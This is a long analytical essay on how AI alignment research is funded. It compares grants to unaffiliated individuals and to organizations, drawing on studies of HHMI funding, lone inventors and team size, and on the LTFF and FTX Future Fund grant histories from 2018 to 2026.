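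None of these records compares how often funders stop paying unsuccessful individuals and unsuccessful organizations. A funder that closely follows a few organizations may hold them to account better than the LTFF could with hundreds of individuals. However, the LTFF found organizations harder to check, and Coefficient Giving spent more hours per grant, which shows only that it had more opportunity to check its grantees.

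### The missing split between individuals and organizations

Manifund's *Announcing Trace* introduces the most comprehensive database of AI safety grants so far. It covers more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, dating back to 2003 and totaling $2.8 billion. Users can look up organizations, funders and cause areas, but the announcement mentions no way to separate grants to individuals from grants to organizations.

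Someone could download the data and classify the recipients by hand, but several gaps would distort the result:

- Fiscal sponsors can make an individual's grant look like a grant to an organization. Miles received his renewal through Ashgro, for example.
- Intermediaries can cause double counting. Coefficient Giving gave the training organization BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes many small grants of its own.
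- Some funders publish few details. Trace itemizes only 9% of the estimated giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which supports urgent projects.
- According to Manifund, AI assigned most of the cause labels, some totals are guesses, and Lightcone Commons is not yet in the database.

Even recent totals can change. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the LTFF's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks as seven back-dated grants entered the public database.

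Any split between individuals and organizations would also look very different by number of grants than by value. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, mostly that year, averaging about $7,200. It aims them at individuals and new projects, including some in biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's 232 AI safety grants in 2025 were worth about 45 times as much as all of BlueDot's combined. Individuals may therefore receive a large share of the field's grants while organizations receive nearly all of its money, but no public database yet gives either share.

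## What studies of other sciences found about individuals, teams and funding

Alignment's grant records don't show how different kinds of funding compare, but economists and sociologists have compared them in older fields. Their findings favour giving good researchers time and freedom, but provide much less support for having them work alone.

### Long-term funding for people in the life sciences

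In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was not worth pursuing. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third. He put almost all his effort into it instead, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work that followed. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if strong results had not come in time.

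In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested whether scientists explore more when their funding doesn't depend on a risky project succeeding. They compared the NIH's standard project grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit medical research organization.

| | NIH project grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
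| What the funder selects | A project | A person |
| Typical term | Three years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| First review | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| After a failed renewal | Funding ends | Two more years of support |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and still needed ordinary grants. They removed people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators and compared how each group's output changed.

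By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their research topics changed more than the prize winners' did.

The study's main weakness is that HHMI did not choose people at random. Its judges may have recognized scientists who were about to try something new anyway. The extra failures make it less likely that HHMI simply picked rising stars, but they don't rule out that possibility. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The study therefore can't separate the effects of patience and freedom from those of money.

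### Funding a person and funding someone to work alone

HHMI investigators stayed at the universities and research institutes that had nominated them, where they typically led groups of 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. The prize winners also ran laboratories at institutions, so the study provides no evidence about what happens when a researcher leaves an institution.

A funder makes two separate decisions: how freely a researcher may change direction, and whether the researcher has colleagues.

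| | Has colleagues at an institution | Works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Funder backs the person | HHMI investigator | Several years' stipend for an unaffiliated researcher's own agenda |
| Funder backs a project | NIH project grant | Rob Long's five-week grant from a Manifund regrantor |

Azoulay and colleagues compared the two cases in the "has colleagues" column. Their results give funders a reason to prefer the first row to the second, which they can act on by giving a researcher at an alignment organization five years of unrestricted money.

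Many grants to unaffiliated alignment researchers, such as Logan Smith's six-month LTFF grants, are much shorter than HHMI's. In the HHMI study, the two groups' output began to diverge only four to five years after appointment, so a funder who judged the programme after two years would have seen no benefit.

HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Publications in the preceding term made no detectable difference to the first decision but had a clear effect on the second.

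A funder that offered these terms to the low-paid outsider in the earlier cost comparison would commit $99,000 a year for five years, plus up to two more years if it did not renew. The maximum, about $690,000, would pay for 16 grants of the LTFF's average size. That is a lot to commit to one person, and HHMI made such commitments only to people with strong records. At appointment, its investigators had published an average of 17 papers in the most-cited 5%. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less accomplished scientists, and that HHMI's feedback might get worse if the programme grew a lot.

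### Lone inventors

A funder might accept failure from most people who work alone if a few of them make discoveries a team would have missed. Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, tested whether inventors face this trade-off. They analysed more than half a million patented inventions and measured success by how often later patents cited each one.

Singh and Fleming found that lone inventors produced fewer breakthroughs and more very poor inventions than teams did, and that the disadvantage was greatest for those who didn't belong to an organization. They argue that this is because collaborators reject more weak ideas early on and have more kinds of knowledge to combine.

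This is some of the most direct evidence against paying people to work alone, but patents don't record why someone had no collaborators. An inventor without an employer may also lack money or equipment, which a grant could provide, or may have failed to get hired because of weaker skills. Patent data also omit inventions that nobody patented.

*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* argues that earlier research, which generally favored teams, ignored whether an invention can be split into parts for different people to develop. For inventions that can't be split, lone inventors who had collaborated in the past could outperform teams.

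This fits John Wentworth's view that organizations can't yet divide the alignment problem into parallel tasks. If he is right, the best candidates for solo funding may be people who have already spent years working with others. Many individual grants instead pay newcomers to work alone until an organization will hire them.

### What one leading colleague adds

Scientists rarely lose colleagues at random, so it is hard to measure what colleagues contribute. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang used the sudden, early deaths of 112 eminent life scientists as a natural experiment. After a death, the scientist's coauthors published 5–8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. Its size depended more on whether the two had worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked near each other.

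A fall of 8% is much smaller than the 2.4-fold advantage that colleagues had to provide in the earlier probability model. But the surviving scientists kept their laboratories and other colleagues, so the study measures what one star adds for people who already have plenty of support. A researcher with no colleagues might benefit much more from gaining one.

The finding about similar ideas is more encouraging for unaffiliated researchers. It suggests that regular calls with an expert on the same problem, even one in another city, could provide part of what a good colleague does. A desk among people who work on other topics might ease loneliness but help the research less.

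### Small teams and the disruption index

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) is the best-known evidence for small groups. It analyses more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Its measure, the disruption index, is high when later work cites a paper but not the paper's sources, as if the paper had replaced them. The index is low when later work cites both, which suggests that the paper developed existing ideas.

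Suppose a new paper cites one older paper, and ten later papers cite at least one of the two. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the older one. The index subtracts the number that cite both from the number that cite only the new paper, then divides by all ten, which gives (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. If two cited only the new paper and six cited both, the index would be −0.4. The index ranges from −1, for purely developmental work, to 1, for purely disruptive work.

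Among papers with one author, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Larger teams were more likely to write highly cited papers, but those papers tended to develop already prominent ideas. The pattern remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for the year, the topic and the individual author. In an earlier draft, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, nearly two thirds of the pattern remained when scientists were compared with themselves. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because small teams attract a different kind of scientist.

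In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely disconnected efforts. This advice resembles the argument for many separate attempts at alignment.

Wu and colleagues reported in their 2017 draft that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This makes the advice harder to follow. They suggest that reviewers may be cautious, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that a funded plan may commit a small team to a fixed course. An unrestricted stipend might avoid the problem of a fixed plan, but if the cause is how funders choose, a grant to an individual could lead to work no more disruptive than a grant to a large group would.

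### The dispute over the index

Critics argue that the index partly measures how many sources a paper cites. Suppose the first paper in the example, which scored 0.4, had also cited a famous work. One of the six papers that cited it without citing its sources also cites the famous work, and 30 other papers cite the famous work but not the new paper. Now five papers cite only the new paper, three cite it with at least one of its sources, and 32 cite only the sources. The index falls to (5 − 3)/40 = 0.05, although the same eight papers still cite the new one.

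Reference lists have grown over time, and larger teams tend to have longer ones. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for this in 7.8 million articles published between 1995 and 2015. After the adjustment, the difference in disruption index scores between teams of two and teams of 25 was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and slightly favoured the larger teams.

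Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years. Lin and colleagues reproduced the result, then found that counting citations for ten years or longer restored small teams' advantage. For 676,831 papers from 2005, five-year and twenty-year citation counts led to opposite results. They concluded that small teams' work often takes a decade or more to be recognized.

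In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged that defence in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until the lists were about as long as those of solo papers. They then found that larger teams scored as more disruptive over every citation period they tried, from two to thirty years.

Deleting references changes which sources a paper appears to build on, so Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, average disruption rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. The new index was much better at distinguishing prizewinning papers from ordinary ones.

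Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that the new index makes nearly everything important look disruptive. Obscure references inflate the scores. If the paper that scored −0.4 had one more reference, which no later paper cites, it would score 1 against that reference and its average would rise to 0.3. Its score on the original index would stay at −0.4.

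| Example paper | Original index | One-reference index |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cited without its one source | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same paper with a famous second source | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Mostly cited together with its one source | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| The same paper with an obscure second source | −0.40 | 0.30 |

Real papers show the same effect. The original index gave negative scores to 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers, and the new one gave positive scores to 106 of those. One of the papers extended an earlier discovery about ultracold gases from one element to another, which is hard to describe as replacing earlier work.

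Lin and colleagues then used 9.4 million articles to compare papers with equally long reference lists. Papers with several authors were still more likely than solo papers to be among the 5% with the lowest scores on the original index. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. The comparison doesn't test whether solo authors more often write the most disruptive papers, which matters more to a funder looking for breakthroughs.

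Lingfei Wu co-wrote the original study and both replies, so the defence comes largely from one group. The critics' evidence also has limits. Huang and Xie say they did not estimate the effect of adding a person to a team, and that larger teams may differ in their topics or resources. At the end of 2026, funders had no good reason to treat it as established that small teams produce more disruptive work.

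### What carries over to alignment

The argument for patient funding is the one that applies best to alignment research, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to biology. People who can fail for several years without losing their income are freer to try something uncertain. But Manso's theory, on which the HHMI study is based, combines tolerance of early failure with rewards for later success. The prospect of a reward discourages people from doing very little in the years when failure is tolerated.

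HHMI could judge whether researchers later succeeded because they worked in an established field. An alignment funder can easily copy HHMI's lenient first review, but it will struggle to reward success if reviewers disagree about which agendas worked. Manso's theory also requires timely feedback, which unaffiliated researchers often lack.

The team-size studies are less informative to funders about working alone, because they measure team size by the number of names on a paper. A professor who publishes a solo paper may discuss it with colleagues every day, while two unaffiliated researchers who write together count as a team of two. An alignment organization with five researchers may also produce papers with only two or three authors. Even if small teams are more disruptive, a funder could back several small organizations.

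Computer science and engineering were the two consistent exceptions to the pattern in the 2019 study. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers in both fields publish mainly at conferences, which their database of papers did not cover. The exceptions may therefore reflect missing data, but they leave little direct evidence about computer science, which matters most here because it is the established field closest to much alignment research.

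Singh and Fleming's result applies only partly to alignment. Colleagues can catch a mistaken proof or a badly designed experiment as well in alignment as in other fields. They judge unusual research agendas less reliably, and may reject good ones. Patent citations are also a poor measure of theoretical work that nobody would patent.

Paper citations have a similar problem. Biologists could check in the lab whether Capecchi's technique worked, so citations of his work eventually reflected a tested success. Researchers may cite an alignment method long before anyone can run such a test. A database of journal articles also leaves out work that researchers publish on forums.

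If small teams' work does take a decade to get recognition, citations will come too late to inform most grant renewals. HHMI's reviews relied less on metrics. Each investigator submitted five papers and a short plan, then defended them before a panel of leading scientists. An alignment funder could do the same for the few people it supports for many years, if it can find enough qualified reviewers who disagree with one another.

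## Funders' positions from 2018 to 2022

HHMI chose accomplished scientists, waited years for results and asked leading researchers to review their work. The funders who first paid unaffiliated alignment researchers relied on short applications, references and their own opinions. The people who spoke publicly for these funders had read the applications and often knew the applicants, so their statements are good evidence of why a fund made a grant, but much weaker evidence that the grant worked, because the funders seldom measured results.

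### The first grants to individuals

In August 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and a sister fund gave $917,000 to five organizations, roughly in proportion to their staff numbers. According to the LTFF's *July 2018* (2018) report, the grants were meant to help the organizations save their employees' time or make them more productive.

A new team of managers then began making much smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists about $4,500 for an informal AI safety meeting timed to coincide with a major machine-learning conference. The round totaled about $95,500, some of which went to established organizations such as MIRI. The managers estimated that they could grant about $800,000 a year to small projects, or $2 million if they included established organizations, according to a summary of the fund's report.

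The next round was much larger, partly because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications opened. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Eighteen of them, totaling 71% of the money, were in individuals' names, though several of those paid for events or teams.

Alex Zhu, one of the managers, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Kunapuli planned to study how organisms and ecosystems survive mutations, as a guide to how an AI system might explore safely. Srinivasan wanted to prove what a particular AI system could and couldn't represent internally. Zhu wrote that all three had promising research directions and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with each of them. He disclosed that he and Srinivasan had founded a company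 together.

A donor could hardly check those reasons. Zhu probably knew far more about a former co-founder than any application could show, but he was also more likely to be biased. As a safeguard, the fund would have MIRI researchers assess the quality of the work.

Oliver Habryka gave more detailed reasons for recommending Alexander Turner's $30,000 grant. Turner was a PhD student who wanted to spend less time teaching and more on alignment. He had worked through mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and produced new ideas quickly. Habryka wanted others to copy this approach, but he thought Turner's topic, how to limit an AI system's side effects, was very unlikely to help with the central problems. He would not have recommended such a large grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted. Four years later he counted Turner's grants among the fund's best, so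 he seems to have been right to defer to those researchers.

Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant was meant to give her time to find the right position. She had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Habryka argued that low salaries left researchers with few savings, so they had to find income quickly when a job didn't work out. He had read little of her research and planned to read much more before recommending any renewal for solo work.

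McCaslin received another $40,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund that November. The fund published only short explanations for that round because its managers were busy with internal restructuring. With the $80,401 she received in 2021, her grants came to about $150,000. They had begun as support between jobs and had become long-term funding for independent research.

### What donors objected to in 2019

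The April round drew more than 180 comments online. Many concerned two recommendations that had little to do with research: $28,000 to give young mathematicians copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about rational thinking, and $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former rationality instructor who was recovering from burnout. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the managers' choices, turned down Lee's grant, first on legal grounds and then because it fell outside the fund's usual scope. Private donors eventually paid for both.

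One critic called Lee's grant a sinecure for a member of the community and wanted the fund to define Connor Flexman's $20,000 grant for independent research much more concretely. Habryka had deliberately left Flexman free to change topics if his planned collaboration went badly. That freedom is a large part of the case for funding individuals, but it also gives donors few specific commitments to hold a grantee to.

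Another donor objected that applicants seemed to need a connection to a manager. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about, though recommendations from people he trusted and good public writing counted for a lot. Checking a stranger properly took at least another five hours, and often ten. Without those checks, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. A critic suggested that if the managers had no time to check people, they should judge proposals without applicants' names. But then the fund could not have backed someone like Turner despite doubts about his topic.

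The fund's $10,000 minimum grant also drew complaints because it encouraged people who needed less to ask for more. Habryka estimated that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer, twice the value of a $1,000 grant, but EA Funds later cut the minimum to $1,000. This helped individuals most, since few organizations need such small grants.

A supporter of the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round counted 20 of its 23 recommendations as grants that small donors and larger funders would have missed. This suggests that the fund was filling a gap, but doesn't show that filling it was worthwhile. In the fund's December 2020 Q&A, Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said that some of the April 2019 grants weren't good and some of the criticism was correct. He wouldn't name the grants, to avoid harming the recipients, so nobody outside the fund could tell whether he meant the grants to researchers.

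### The disagreement inside the fund in 2020

The Q&A followed a round in which the Long-Term Future Fund awarded $505,000 to ten recipients (*November 2020*, 2020), after receiving three times as many applications as in the previous round. Participants asked why nearly all the money had gone to individuals and whether the fund would keep supporting them. The managers had agreed on the grants but gave different reasons for making them.

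Adam Gleave saw most individual grants as a bridge to employment, and he wanted a compelling case before funding anyone to work alone for long. He thought most AI safety organizations could grow by only 10–30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. After seven years, an organization of ten people would have about 20 at the lower rate and more than 60 at the higher one.

Gleave's median guess was that organizations' growth would overtake the supply of new people within three to seven years, after which the fund would give a smaller share of its grants to individuals. Until then, grants could give talented people time to develop, and some might found organizations.

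One participant thought money could speed up the field's growth. They suggested organizations built around engineering or data, which might absorb $10 million to $100 million a year. They also pointed out that with only one large funder in the field, founders had reason to design organizations that worked well when small. Gleave agreed that more large funders would help, but thought research was unusually hard to expand because people learn it by apprenticeship, whereas technology companies can grow quickly by hiring people who already know how to program. He doubted that better use of senior researchers' time could do more than double a research field's growth rate.

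Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic about funding independent work, partly because jobs were so scarce that organizations were turning down good people. Gleave accepted that jobs were scarce but preferred to help organizations hire faster.

Habryka's view depended more on what other funders were doing. He wanted the LTFF to act like an early-stage investor, with other funders taking over once a project was established. The fund lacked the staff to evaluate large organizations, and funding three of them at $500,000 a year each would have used almost its whole budget. He was trying to get better at predicting which projects could win long-term support elsewhere. Gleave was more open to a second team, or even a separate fund, for larger grants.

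Gleave's and Bergal's reasons would weaken if organizations created enough jobs, and one of Habryka's would weaken if other funders began making small grants. Neither change would affect Habryka's other reason, that much of the research suited individuals and small teams. So the fund's many grants to individuals in 2020 don't show that its managers wanted a field of people working alone.

### Was the fund sceptical of independent researchers?

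The May 2021 report contained evidence for both sides of this dispute. Explaining Adam Shimi's grant, Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He also said he would rather have 10 researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than 11 who each produce one, although the total is the same. His reasons were that a larger field spends more time communicating and that the average researcher's reputation affects who joins next.

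But the round also included $35,000 for John Wentworth's independent research. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, four of the six managers gave that grant the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one gave no score.

The argument began in June in the comments on Vollmer's announcement, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*. Vollmer had remarked that great grants were hard to find. A commenter replied that this might only be true of grants the managers liked, since they were "skeptical of funding independent researchers". The commenter cited Sempere's review of the fund's early grants as evidence that independent researchers had done better than organizations, but admitted that the sample was small.

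Habryka rejected the description. He knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers, and he expected many great things to come from them. But he thought independent research was a trap for some people, who would waste their talent and might have a very bad time. Vollmer added that the LTFF's highest-rated grant ever had probably gone to an independent researcher. Vollmer had just learned of Sempere's review from the comment and had not read it.

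The commenter's evidence was too limited to settle the question. Sempere couldn't assess roughly a quarter of the grants, so a few hidden successes or failures could change any comparison between groups. The fund's own ratings couldn't settle it either, because the managers gave them before the work was done.

The commenter's stronger point was that applicants are better placed to decide, because they know their own temperament, research interests and job prospects much better than a busy grantmaker does. The commenter also warned that grantmakers get little honest feedback, because everyone who wants money has a reason to flatter them. This is a good argument for believing applicants who say that no organization would suit them, but it is less persuasive for newcomers, who may not know how they will cope with working alone.

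### The comparison with doctoral study

The commenter then asked why the fund worried about independent research but paid for PhDs, which can also waste people's time and make them miserable. The round that supported Wentworth had included $250,000 for Amon Elders's doctorate. The commenter argued that since a PhD takes five to ten times as long as a typical grant, the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for one.

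Habryka said he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. He thought the fund supported far more people for independent research, though he hadn't counted. But he didn't accept that the risk grows in proportion to time, because many students quit when a PhD doesn't suit them.

If half of the unsuited students quit after one year and the rest stay for five, they lose three years on average, compared with one year for an unsuited researcher on a one-year grant. A PhD would then be three times as risky rather than five, and a student who finishes at least has a degree.

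The commenter suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. Habryka thought the fund had done this a few times. This option would limit the loss from a bad fit, but only if grantees could afford to stop before they had other income.

### Mentors as the scarce resource

In 2021 Buck Shlegeris was a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruism community, and was helping to run a new research organization. When asked to comment on 19 ways to produce more research and researchers, he favoured building and expanding research organizations and training programmes. He was pessimistic about a database of research projects because he thought people's lack of mentors was a more important problem. He thought raising more money would be almost useless.

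Shlegeris had an obvious interest in research organizations, but he was very willing to fund individuals who could name a mentor to supervise them and accept some responsibility for the results. He could then approve a grant in about two hours, spending half an hour with the applicant, half an hour with the mentor and an hour on other work. At that rate, five hours a week would be enough to support about 40 people on four-month grants.

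Shlegeris suggested that mentors spend one to two hours a week with each person, so 40 people would need 40 to 80 hours of mentoring a week, at least eight times as much time as his own work as grantmaker. The mentors would also do part of the vetting, which helps explain why he didn't think a shortage of grantmakers was holding research back. The LTFF often had to assess applicants without a mentor to help vet them.

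He said there was plenty of mentoring available for the most promising newcomers, and that he would happily spend ten hours a week managing three more of them. He advised people who were talented but less exceptional to learn a specific skill first, such as programming or machine learning, so that they had something to offer a senior researcher. He also thought it unhealthy for people to spend years drifting around the field without success, and preferred that they get funding, try very hard for a while, and make a clean break if it didn't work out.

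Shlegeris's position falls between Gleave's and Bergal's. He cared more about whether someone experienced was paying attention to a researcher's work than about whether the researcher had an employer. A funder who agrees with him should ask solo applicants about their supervision before asking why they don't have an employer.

### Faster applications and plentiful money

By 2021 the LTFF could act on more of its managers' ideas. It had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. On 17 June it began accepting applications at any time instead of in fixed rounds. It aimed to decide most cases within 21 days and all within 42. Payment typically took another three and a half weeks, so many successful applicants could expect the money within about six weeks.

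This mattered most to people without a salary. An organization with reserves can usually wait a few months for a decision, but someone between jobs may have to take the first offer. Josh Jacobson, who had received an LTFF grant, knew of people who would have applied but found no round open and moved on to work they thought less valuable.

Funding became easier to find during the year. In December Vollmer said that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund had both recently received large sums and had made dozens of grants since their last published reports. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran his own grants programme at about this time. He said that the LTFF offered to fund every good AI proposal he received, and that another person offered to fund those the LTFF didn't want.

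Shlegeris said that in his own grant decisions he usually asked whether a grant might damage the community, not whether it was worth the money. He guessed that another $100 billion would raise the total value of work on the long-term future by only about 20%, because people and good projects were scarcer than money. A funder who believes this has little reason to prefer an outsider who costs $99,000 to an employee who costs $250,000 just because the outsider costs less. The better reason to fund the outsider is that no organization has room for them.

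### Regranting at the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It ran an open call, made grants its staff chose, and gave more than a hundred people budgets for regranting. A regrantor found a person or project and recommended a grant. The fund's staff checked for legal problems, conflicts of interest and possible harm, and normally approved the grant if they found none.

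Regranting made it easier to fund individuals, mainly because only one person had to be enthusiastic about a grant. A regrantor who already knew a researcher's work also didn't need to spend hours collecting references. Small grants no longer depended on the limited time of a few central staff, and a researcher could get money without knowing that a fund existed.

Suppose five managers vote on an unusual proposal, and each independently has a 20% chance of liking it. A majority will support it about 6% of the time. If any one of them can fund it alone, the chance rises to 67%. But letting managers fund alone also makes harmful grants more likely. A harmful proposal that each manager has a 5% chance of liking would win a majority about once in 900 votes, but at least one manager would support it 23% of the time. Regranting therefore depends on how well the central check catches harmful proposals.

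The LTFF had tried something similar on a small scale in April 2019. Its managers worried that voting favoured grants that everyone vaguely liked but nobody was excited about. Partway through, they let each manager direct 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless another manager vetoed a grant. The change added one grant and removed another.

That small change suggests that regranting's main advantage is a wider search rather than the voting rule. The LTFF managers all chose from the same applications, while a hundred regrantors could look in a hundred different places. How much this helped would depend on whom the fund chose as regrantors. Regrantors who shared friends and opinions would find many of the same people, and researchers who knew none of them would still have to use the open call.

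### The collapse of November 2022

The Future Fund lasted less than nine months. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors later showed that Bankman-Fried had stolen billions of dollars from customers.

Some grantees had left jobs or turned down other work for grants they would never receive. Others had received their grants but didn't know whether they could keep them, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes order recipients to return payments. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million grant, but an individual who had already spent a stipend on rent could not easily do the same.

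A researcher who had received and spent half of an $80,000 grant would lose the other $40,000 in the collapse and might have to repay the first half too. An organization that got a fifth of its budget from the same donor could cut spending, use its reserves or ask its other funders for help. Most unaffiliated researchers had only one source of funding. In 2019 the LTFF had given the research organization Ought $50,000 partly because nearly all its money came from two sources.

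The money ran out because of fraud at the donor's company, not bad grants, so the failure is weak evidence about whether regrantors chose well. It also came too early for anyone to judge most of the research.

Other funders immediately became more cautious. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its work on the long-term future while it reconsidered its funding bar, though it invited applications from people who had lost FTX money. The LTFF also raised its bar. As a result, some researchers lost their FTX grants just as the LTFF, the obvious alternative, stopped funding work it would have supported a few months earlier.

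## Funders' positions from 2023 to 2026

Alignment funding was scarce in 2023 and growing quickly by 2026. Funders' views on whether to back individuals or organizations changed with their budgets, although nobody published a controlled comparison of the two during that period.

### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023, eight months after the FTX collapse, John Wentworth argued that a lack of money was holding back alignment grantmaking. Someone who agreed explained that FTX's grants and low funding bar had drawn many new people and projects into the field. The people stayed after the money disappeared, and other funders received more applications in their next rounds than they could handle.

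That year the LTFF put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its funding bar, because it did not know how much money it would have. Applications from people trained in SERI MATS, a mentored programme, added to the pressure. According to a post that a participant quoted in Zhang's September 2023 session, many people from the programme had applied to continue the research they began there, and their applications were urgent and better than usual.

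Others thought the field was short of grantmakers. Open Philanthropy staff had reportedly said they couldn't find enough qualified people to give money away faster. One participant objected that Open Philanthropy had also raised its funding bar, as funders do when money is limited. Both accounts may be right, since the LTFF couldn't fund every application it liked, while Open Philanthropy had more money but very few people to read technical proposals.

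A participant compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022:

| | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $70 million | About $5 million |
| Grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

The participant concluded that individuals and small projects were more short of money than organizations. A well-known organization might even get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual would get $10,000 from the LTFF, because both grants take a similar amount of work and the organization is easier to trust.

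Another participant thought the main factor was whether grantmakers already knew the applicant. On this view, well-known people start organizations, while less well-known people have a better chance of funding if they ask for a small sum to work alone. If so, some of grantmakers' apparent preference for organizations would be a preference for people they already know.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated in Zhang's session that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, so few individuals had a second chance with the larger funder. Open Philanthropy also funded part of the LTFF. One participant in the July discussion estimated its share at about 40%, and another believed that the historical share was about two thirds.

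Some people hoped governments would fill the gap. One participant said they would prefer no funding to public funding. The participant expected politicians to follow political interests or defer to prominent experts. They also expected people with useless projects to outnumber everyone else and set the standards for later grants.

Others were less worried. One said that private funders also rely mostly on superficial signs of quality, while universities give many bright people time to follow their own judgement. Another thought that interpretability and other experimental work would suffer less, because experiments give researchers useful feedback.

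Someone suggested pairing unaffiliated researchers with professors, who could mentor newcomers and can apply for grants that individuals can't. A sceptic replied that professors with time to mentor would presumably already be admitting more PhD students.

### New organizations or more individuals

In his 2023 call for more AI safety organizations, Marius Hobbhahn guessed that suitable people outnumbered available places by between 2 and 20 times. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, an alignment organization, and its first hiring round had attracted many more good applicants than it could employ. He used no formal method for his estimate, and he acknowledged that, as a founder, he was likely to favour new organizations.

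Hobbhahn saw independent research as a temporary solution for a few people. He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and he had the impression that women were less willing than men to take it. He also thought most people work better in a team.

He wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He thought existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in about four years, or 78% a year. Adam Gleave had guessed in 2020 that most could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. Even at 30%, tenfold growth takes almost nine years.

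Hobbhahn therefore suggested a standard starter package for groups of up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year to cover pay, compute and an office. In the earlier cost comparison, a low-paid outsider cost $99,000 and an employee $250,000, so a new group's cost per person could be close to either figure.

He argued that the field would lose little if such a group failed, because most of its members would not otherwise have worked on alignment and could look for other jobs in the field afterwards. The same is true of many people on individual grants, so this argument supports funding more of both. Only his claims about teamwork and about who would apply favour organizations.

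The usual objection was that a new group would have no experienced mentors. Hobbhahn replied that many fairly junior people could mentor others, and that too many experienced people worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. But his higher estimate of available talent assumed decent mentoring, so the size of the opportunity depends on whether he was right that junior people could provide it.

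One person who replied had led a machine-learning team before spending a year and a half on alignment research, with some help from a small LTFF grant. Many organizations had rejected them, and they were tired of having no colleagues. They offered to start an organization or join one, and later added that the discussion had led to a good job. Their case supports Hobbhahn's claim that employers overlook capable people, though this person didn't need a new organization to find work.

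Another person worried that more organizations would mean more conflicts, leaks of dangerous information and accidental contributions to AI capabilities. They proposed new groups inside existing organizations instead. Someone else had once preferred expanding existing organizations, but after talking to staff there concluded that growth was much harder than it looked.

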